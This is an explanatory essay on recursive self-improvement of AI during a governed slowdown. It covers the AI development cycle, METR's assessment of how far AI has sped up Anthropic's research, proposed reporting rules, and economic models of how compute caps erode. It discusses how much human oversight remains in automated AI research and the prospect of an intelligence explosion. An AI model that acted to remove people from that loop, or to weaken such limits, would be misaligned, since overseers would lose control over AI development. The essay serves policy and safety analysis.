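# Recursive self-improvement of AI during a governed slowdown

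## What recursive self-improvement is, and what a slowdown would restrict

Recursive self-improvement, sometimes called self-optimisation, is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. For most of the field's history, humans did all the work of developing AI. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now give a growing share of that work to their own models, and governments face the question of whether to limit the pace of this process. A governed slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development under rules, with checks on compliance. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached, whether or not it is on sale.

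What a slowdown achieves depends on which of the developers' activities it touches, so the activities come first.

### One turn of the development cycle

A new model begins with an idea, such as a better way to filter the training text or a change to the structure of the network. Researchers turn the idea into code. Because a full training run is expensive, they first try the idea on a small model and compare it with a small model trained the old way. Ideas that help go into a large training run, which can tie up thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developers then evaluate what the model can do, where it fails and whether it behaves as they intended. If it is good enough, they put it to work, and the process becomes a loop because the model also helps the company with the next round of ideas, code and experiments.

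Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* divides AI development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). AI has advanced furthest in engineering. Anthropic's Claude models write most of the code that the company merges, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it traced the fault to a single debugging flag. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days of work.

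Claude's performance in research is more mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out experiments someone else has specified, but falls well short of them in choosing goals. In one project, the company gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they indicate that people are still needed mostly at the start of the cycle and in judging the results.

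Small loops of this kind already run from end to end. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes language models harder to trick into harmful answers. In each round, the system attacks the current model and keeps the attacks that worked. It tries combinations of attack data and training method in low-compute pilot runs, then runs full training on a shortlist. A new version passes only if it is safer, still follows instructions and has not begun refusing too many harmless requests. The best version that passes becomes the model to attack in the next round, and the loop stops if none passes. Across four models, the average success rate of one attack method not used in training fell from 86% to 31%. However, only the model improves from round to round, because the search procedure and the tests stay fixed.

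### Compute, labour, data and software progress

The cycle has three inputs: compute, labour and data. Compute is computing power, which developers measure in operations (FLOP) or chips. Research compute is the part they use to develop AI, through experiments, AI agents doing research, and final training runs. Labour comes from human researchers and engineers, and now also from AI agents. Models learn from data, and they increasingly produce or select it for their successors.

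AI labour differs from human labour in one respect that matters a great deal for a slowdown: a company makes it out of compute. Running a trained model, for customers or inside the company, is called inference, and every AI research agent is an instance of it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), sets out the relation as

L = C × A

where L is the amount of AI labour, C the compute devoted to the research and A the efficiency with which the AI turns compute into work. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of a research agent, and one of those copies finds a method that halves the compute each needs. The company can now run 20,000 copies on the same chips, and the extra 10,000 can look for the next saving. Twice the labour need not bring twice the progress, since copies duplicate one another's efforts and good ideas get harder to find. But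 the company has doubled its research staff without buying a chip.

Software progress means getting more capability from the same compute through better algorithms, data and training methods. One way to measure it is by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take that amount to have fallen by a factor of about three a year over the past decade, and cite work on recent models that puts the factor nearer six. Effective compute is compute adjusted for these gains. If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations each year, and its methods become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute will rise to 3 × 10²⁶ next year and 9 × 10²⁶ the year after, even though the number of operations stays the same.

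Software is one of three sources of growth in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply its yearly factor of 3 by 1.5 for hardware that gives more compute per dollar and 2.5 for rising investment, which makes 11.25. If a slowdown froze the two hardware factors completely and left software alone, effective compute would grow ninefold over two years instead of about 127-fold. But if each further step in capability takes the same multiple of effective compute, about 45% of the progress would still happen.

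The calculation is an illustration and a poor forecast. The factor of three comes from a period when researchers had more compute for experiments each year. A freeze might lower it, while AI agents that are good at research might raise it. Effective compute is also only a proxy for capability, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability grows in proportion to it or far more slowly.

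### From routine assistance to the full loop

People disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term "recursive self-improvement" applies. Some leading companies use it for any feedback from AI on improving models, while others reserve it for AI that pursues that improvement fully autonomously, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer published by Fortune. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Ord uses the term very broadly, covering everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and he includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out.

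The inclusive sense is more useful for writing rules, because rule-writers have to decide where along the range a rule starts to apply. At the near end, a chatbot suggests a few lines of code and an engineer pastes them in. Further along, agents write and edit whole files, run the code, and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic placed its own practice at this stage in mid-2026. Beyond that, people would only set directions and judge results. Full recursive self-improvement is the far end, where each AI builds its successor with no human involvement. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

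While people judge the results, the loop can go no faster than they can review them. Anthropic has already found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing large amounts of code. At the last step along the range, people no longer judge the results, so the pace depends on compute and on how quickly the AI finds efficiencies.

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, argued in 1965 that such a loop would run away. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The step from his definition to a better machine is hard to fault, but the step from there to an explosion is weaker, because his premises do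 not specify how much better each machine would be, how long it would take to build or how many experiments its design would need. Systems far less capable than the one Good defined also matter for a slowdown, because a model that is worse than the best researchers at choosing problems can still speed up those researchers' work.

In a 2015 survey of self-improving software, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. In self-modification, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. In self-improvement, the program does get better, but within a fixed design, and the gains diminish. Recursive self-improvement requires that the program can replace its own methods more than once, and that each version is better than the last at producing the next.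 The safety loop of Zheng and colleagues does not meet this standard, because its procedure never changes. A company whose newest model finds better training methods than the previous one could comes much closer, though people are still part of the system that is improving.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is and is sceptical of the whole idea. An improvement loop needs a signal that distinguishes better results from worse ones, and something that can revise that signal when it misleads. Models have improved quickly in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so provide such a signal. Salvaggio does not think this shows that they are gaining the other abilities the loop would need. Many copies of one trained model also tend to converge on the same approaches, and he compares a closed loop of them to a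 microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

Anthropic responds to this kind of doubt that great ideas are rare in AI anyway, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models now do well. The two sides disagree about whether models will acquire research judgement as they have acquired other skills. If Salvaggio's objection holds, it counts against the full loop under present methods, but much less against the partial loop, where people supply the variety and the judgement.

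For a regulator, the "self" in recursive self-improvement is probably best defined as the whole development operation, with its models, staff, chips and data taken together. When Claude writes training code, it is usually helping to train a different model. A rule against AI systems modifying themselves would therefore miss nearly all of this work.

### Pauses, slowdowns and delayed releases

A pause is a slowdown in which the permitted pace is zero. Under any other slowdown, development continues more slowly. Both differ from a prohibition like the one the Future of Life Institute called for in a 2025 open letter, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reprinted in its newsletter. That prohibition would apply to a product, superintelligence, and would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

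In a delayed release, the company already has the model but withholds it from some or all customers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with restricted access, because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those that had led to earlier restrictions on Anthropic's models. Such a delay can reduce misuse by outsiders, but it does not by itself stop the developer from using the model in its own research. Anthropic decided in November 2026 to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Pretraining is the long first stage of a training run, so putting it off is a stronger measure that postpones the date at which the model exists. The company can still apply whatever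 it learns about training methods in those six weeks when the run starts.

Proposals have often targeted training runs or releases. A 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In June 2026, Amodei argued that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Neither approach restricts the research in the middle of the development cycle. If the law forbids runs above a certain size, researchers and their AI agents can still develop ideas, write code and test it on small models, and every method that works improves the permitted runs. If the law restricts only release, large runs can continue too, and developers can use the newest model in their research.

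Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* points out that progress that depends on more compute has natural delays. A better training method, by contrast, can go into use as soon as someone has written the code. Methods developed during a freeze also remain usable afterward, so in the two-year example above, the first large run after the freeze would start with a ninefold gain in efficiency. This is an overhang, meaning capability that a developer could gain quickly from accumulated chips or methods once limits are lifted or broken.

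A cap on training size slows research somewhat. Findings on small models can fail on large ones, as happened with Anthropic's supervision experiment, and a company barred from large training runs cannot find out which of its results hold at that scale. How much this slows research is an empirical question. The designer of a slowdown cannot assume that research on methods stops when large training runs do.

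### How this became a policy question in 2026

The debate moved towards that middle part of the cycle within about six months. In its June report, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In late July, AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) puts the number of signatories from AI companies at more than 1,200. *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* (Shivam) stresses that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That probably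 helped it collect signatures from both OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress now. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, and that extra time had become worth having because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but it asks for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, such as a waiting period before a new model may help to build later ones. Representative Greg Casar replied the same night that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned outright.

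## Measuring how much AI research AI systems already do

How much a limit on research would slow a company depends on how much of that research its AI systems do and how much faster they make the company. These can differ widely. If AI writes nine-tenths of a company's code but the staff spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, the next model may arrive hardly any sooner. Companies mostly publish the share of work that AI does, but a slowdown is meant to limit the pace of progress, which is much harder to measure.

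### From chip code to research questions

AI's contribution is easiest to measure where a computer can score the result. In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further proposals. DeepMind used it to speed up a kernel, a small piece of code that runs one operation on the chips. The new kernel was 23% faster and cut a Gemini model's training time by about 1%. These figures imply that the original kernel took up about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

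Anthropic tests how well its models can optimize training code by asking them to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its model made the program run about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer model made it run about 52 times as fast. The models' skill improved greatly, but a program that can be sped up that much was far from efficient to begin with. Engineers have already tuned the code behind frontier training runs, so a comparable speed-up there is unlikely.

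Models also produce training material for their successors, including synthetic data and training environments, which are tasks with an automatic check, such as a broken program and the tests that a repair must pass. The safety loop of Zheng and colleagues automates this kind of work, and it cut the success rate of one unseen attack by more than half. That result concerns one property of a model. It doesn't show how much a frontier company's next model depends on data from the last one, and companies guard that information closely.

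*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) is a small outside test of how well AI agents run experiments. It gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had written the original papers then judged the agents' papers and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the agents got the code to work, so their weakness lay in the research itself.

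Proposing research directions is the kind of work that has been measured least and has the fewest claims made about it. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. Summarising the findings of outside assessors, he wrote that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and he said that many of their conclusions matched his.

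### Shares of code, shares of research and a milestone

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code has passed review and joined the company's main codebase, so the measure excludes code that reviewers rejected. However, it counts a routine test file as much as a new training algorithm of the same length, and it doesn't count work other than writing code.

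A simple formula shows why that matters. Suppose researchers spend a fraction p of their time on coding, and AI makes the coding k times faster. If they need code and everything else in fixed proportions, their overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If researchers spend half their time on coding and AI makes it ten times faster, S is about 1.8. S never passes 2, however fast coding becomes. The assumption of fixed proportions could be wrong in either direction. Researchers gain more if they use faster coding to replace some of their thinking, for example by trying twenty variants of an idea instead of working out which one is best. But they may also write a lot of code that they wouldn't have bothered with before, in which case the volume of code overstates the gain. Thomas Kwa of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for frontier companies,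 has tried to infer the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers from their code output. His result depends heavily on such assumptions, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his.

Anthropic's second measure, an index published in September 2026, comes closer to research. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries out the work and people supervise it. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in those ratings would distort the index. The share could also rise without people handing over any of their work. If people kept leading 100 projects while agents started 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude's share by number of projects would go from zero to 26%. To rule this out, an outsider would need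 to know how the index weights large and small pieces of work.

OpenAI reports a milestone instead of a percentage. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Reaching this milestone depends on which tasks the company picks and how much help it permits. In OpenAI's own data, over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Because that figure excludes failed tasks, agents completed less than half of all tasks of this length on their own. They would still save researchers a great deal of time if a few minutes of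 help were enough to finish a day's work, but little if someone had to watch throughout.

### Asking the staff

One possible measure is users' own estimates of how much faster they work with the models. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and they said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. By October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Both productivity estimates appear in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and come from informal Slack polls and interviews.

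The 12 is not a measure of the company's pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It criticised that report's survey of model use for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

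Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems but have others. METR has had software developers do some of their tasks with AI and some without. In a February update, METR (2026) reports that developers in the newer round held back some of the tasks on which AI would have helped them most. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, for fear of having to do it by hand. An experiment missing such tasks will understate the gain from AI, and the bias probably grows as people rely more on the tools.

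### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the pace of AI R&D across a whole company. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

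The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

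METR's estimate includes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and they make a large difference. They are why the estimate is higher than the earlier figure of 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. An outsider who tracked only the models on sale would have seen a weaker acceleration, or could have doubted that there was one.

The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for this drop. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later climb look too steep. Or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case comparing them would hide some of Anthropic's progress.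 The first explanation would favour an estimate nearer 1.4, but the public evidence is not enough to tell which is correct.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It reasons partly by elimination. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025 but cannot explain why it lasted. The staff's accounts are also consistent with AI having doubled the pace, though they told METR that AI still mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. The argument by elimination is only as strong as METR's list of alternative causes, which readers of the public version cannot check.

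That is because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and describe what was missing. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also reports that its own staff disagreed and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster.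 This is a serious argument during a slowdown, because a report meant to help restrain AI research could end up spreading the methods that accelerate it.

Some uncertainty would remain even with full access. The index covers tasks that a computer or a model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate any multiple of it. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and notes that the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but has little confidence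 in that finding. The next section covers the separate question of whether the gains compound.

### Does this contradict Anthropic's own finding?

In September, Anthropic reported that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. This and METR's estimate of "around twice" can both be true, because Anthropic's statement concerns only the speed-up that AI causes, while METR's estimate covers all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, AI alone raises the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times. The same calculation at the top of METR's confidence interval gives 2.4. METR's data also run to the end of October and include models that Anthropic was still training in September. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

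So the numbers are compatible. The disagreement, which goes back to Anthropic's August risk report, is about how the company described its position. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also judged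 that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains that the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI must be a plausible cause. On this wording, AI does not have to account for the whole doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company seems to have adopted that view within days. In a filing for its stock market listing dated 2 November, it said it might imminently meet the threshold, and in an updated version dated 10 November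 it treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo.

The evidence as a whole suggests that AI has probably made Anthropic's progress on gradable tasks substantially faster, perhaps by half or more, but people still choose the problems and step in to keep many of the longer tasks from failing. No comparable outside assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind exists, so extending the estimate to the rest of the industry would be guesswork.

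### What companies should report

A regulator who wants to know whether a slowdown is working needs better data than a share of merged code. Cunningham and colleagues name the biggest unknowns that companies could feasibly fill in public: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and how many technical advances come from AI. Together with the weaknesses of the existing measures, their list suggests asking each company for the following, every quarter:

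- Scores for all its models, including unreleased ones, on a fixed set of tests, with the date on which each finished training. Some of the tests should be secret and some should involve messy tasks that people grade.
- The compute it now needs to reach a fixed level of performance. This is the most direct measure of software progress, and it would show methods improving even while a cap holds training runs at the same size.
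- Its research compute, split between experiments, AI agents and final training runs, and its research headcount. Without these, nobody can tell whether AI or some other input caused an acceleration.
- A list of the changes that improved its models most, with an account of who or what proposed, built and tested each one. Outside reviewers should grade a sample, so that the company's own models do not rate their own contribution.
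- Records of the long tasks it gives to agents, with failures included, and the human time that each one took.

Staff surveys can supplement this list, but a regulator should not base a limit on them. A small randomised trial would provide better evidence if an outsider draws the tasks from the team's real queue, so that researchers cannot hold back those they dread doing without AI.

The regulator should also fix the baseline period and the method of calculation before the first report is due. METR's alternatives gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 on a single company's data, so a company that can choose its method afterwards can often choose which side of a threshold it lands on. The regulator should receive the figures unredacted but in confidence, which would keep the details from competitors and address McCandlish's worry about a roadmap. The public version could give the overall rate, its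 range of error and a description of everything left out.

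## Estimating how much progress continues when compute is limited

METR measured Anthropic's pace while the company's compute was still growing. A slowdown would stop or reverse that growth. Nobody has yet observed a frontier company working under such a limit, so estimates of what would happen come from models. In some models, progress nearly stops when compute stops growing, while in others it speeds up even without new chips. Most of the disagreement is about how much AI labour can achieve without more experiments, and how quickly good ideas run out.

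### How fast a fixed cap erodes

A cap on the size of training runs is the easiest limit to analyse, because it does not restrict research. If software progress continues at a factor of three a year, the gain is ninefold after two years and 243-fold after five. To cancel this growth, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, which would lower a cap of 10²⁶ operations to about 4 × 10²³ in five years.

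Researchers estimate the factor of three indirectly, by crediting software with whatever gain in capability the growth in training compute does not explain. Errors in the compute figures therefore carry over into the estimate, and good figures have been scarce since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main results. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) included the later stages of training and arrived at 3.5. In 2026, Ho estimated a factor of 10 for the whole process. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives lower rates for pretraining, of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 at frontier scale.

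| Software progress per year | What the estimate covers | Effective size of a fixed cap after 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining, small models (Gundlach et al.) | 2.3× | 7.6× |
| 2.5× | Pretraining, frontier scale (Gundlach et al.) | 6.3× | 98× |
| 3× | Pretraining (Ho and others) | 9× | 243× |
| 3.5× | All training stages (Whitfill and colleagues) | 12× | 525× |
| 10× | All training stages (Ho) | 100× | 100,000× |

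An error in the yearly rate compounds. If a legislature plans for a yearly factor of 3 and the true factor is 10, after five years a run at the cap will have about 400 times the effective compute the legislature planned for. Even a single estimate can be very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to about 37.

Many of the gains also depend on scale, which is why Gundlach and colleagues find faster progress at the frontier than in small models. A method that halves the compute needed for a very large run may do little for a small one. Some methods help at any size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a test of three of them on a small model: two changes to the network's design and a faster way to do one of its main calculations. Without them, the model would have needed about 3.5 times the compute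 to predict text equally well. That figure is the total gain from all three methods, not a yearly rate.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how much scale could matter. In the usual accounting, capability depends on A × T, where A is the efficiency of the methods and T the training compute. In their alternative it is

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 10 and A rises from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100, because the newer methods only improve capability in larger runs. A training cap would then stop losing effectiveness without any further action.

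They also caution against counting on this, because companies may have developed methods that suit large runs simply because they expected to have large runs. Under a lasting cap, companies would look for methods that improve runs of the permitted size, as university researchers already do. Erosion might then be slow at first and speed up as research adapts, so a regulator who sees little of it in the first year should not assume that the cap will stay effective.

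### Whether AI labour can replace compute

A stricter slowdown would also limit the compute available for research. But a company can still run more AI agents on the same chips by making each agent use less compute. With more agents, it can plan experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and stop the hopeless ones early. It still eventually has to test its ideas, which takes compute.

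Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, L is the research labour and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below zero, each input limits what the other can achieve, so fixed compute caps the pace of progress however much labour is added.

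With equal weights (α = 0.5), ρ = −0.2, and K and L both starting at 1, Y also starts at 1. If labour grows tenfold while K stays at 1, L^ρ falls to 10^−0.2, or about 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ = −5 gives about 2.8 times the original pace. A hundredfold increase in labour gives about 6 times the original pace. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, the average approaches 0.5, and the pace approaches 0.5^−5, or 32 times the original.

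| Labour, with compute fixed | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 100× | 10× | 6.0× | 3.9× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× | 4.9× |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32× | 5.7× |

With ten times the labour, the three values of ρ give nearly the same result, so a company can learn little about where the ceiling is from its experience so far. The formula also implies that a limit on experiment compute slows a company more once its research is heavily automated. If ρ is −0.2, a company with ordinary staffing that loses nine-tenths of its experiment compute slows by a factor of 3.6. A company that already has 100 times the labour slows by a factor of 5.7 after the same loss.

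Sceptics of a runaway loop take ρ from the rest of the economy. One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to −0.4, at which even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up software progress less than sixfold. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reports that economists' estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times. Davidson thinks we can learn little about AI research from them. Economists typically study cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Their data cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Long-run estimates are also closer to zero than short-run ones, perhaps because producers eventually reorganise around whatever is plentiful,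 which fast AI researchers might do in days.

Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments grows even when compute does not. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the size of the largest runs matter, and better software does not increase their number. Davidson responds that frontier runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips for ten years, which made such experiments scarcer, yet software progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a rigid limit, but weaker evidence about what happens when compute stops growing, because total research compute and research staff both rose quickly in those years and could have made up for the scarcity.

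In a rough note, Davidson tentatively estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and that there is a 10–40% chance of what he calls a software intelligence explosion. He uses the term to mean that effective compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily research compute and staff can replace each other. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They measured substitutability by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

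The same data gave opposite results depending on how compute was measured. Counting compute in operations gave a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace it. When compute was instead counted in experiments of near-frontier size, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

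The reversal comes from how the price of each input changed. A computing operation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if compute could replace people. But frontier training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

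Neither number is reliable enough to base a rule on. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most cases, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and every year. With that ratio fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, which is a very different split. They suggest that companies could properly measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of both. That would be expensive. Asking research managers what they would gain from doubling each input would cost less but provide weaker evidence.

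### Diminishing returns and the strength of the loop

Even if AI labour could fully replace compute, progress would slow if each new idea were harder to find than the last. A standard model from the economics of innovation expresses this as

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

where A is again software efficiency, R is research effort (labour and compute combined), λ is how much extra effort helps, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues assume, from rough data, that research effort has been tripling each year while software efficiency also tripled. That makes the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research, about 1.

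How quickly software progress erodes a compute cap depends heavily on whether research effort keeps growing. If λ and β are both 1 and research effort freezes when software efficiency is tripling each year, efficiency then rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant multiple. It reaches 3.2 times its starting level after two years and 6.5 times after five. If research effort had kept growing as before, it would have reached 9 times after two years and 243 times after five.

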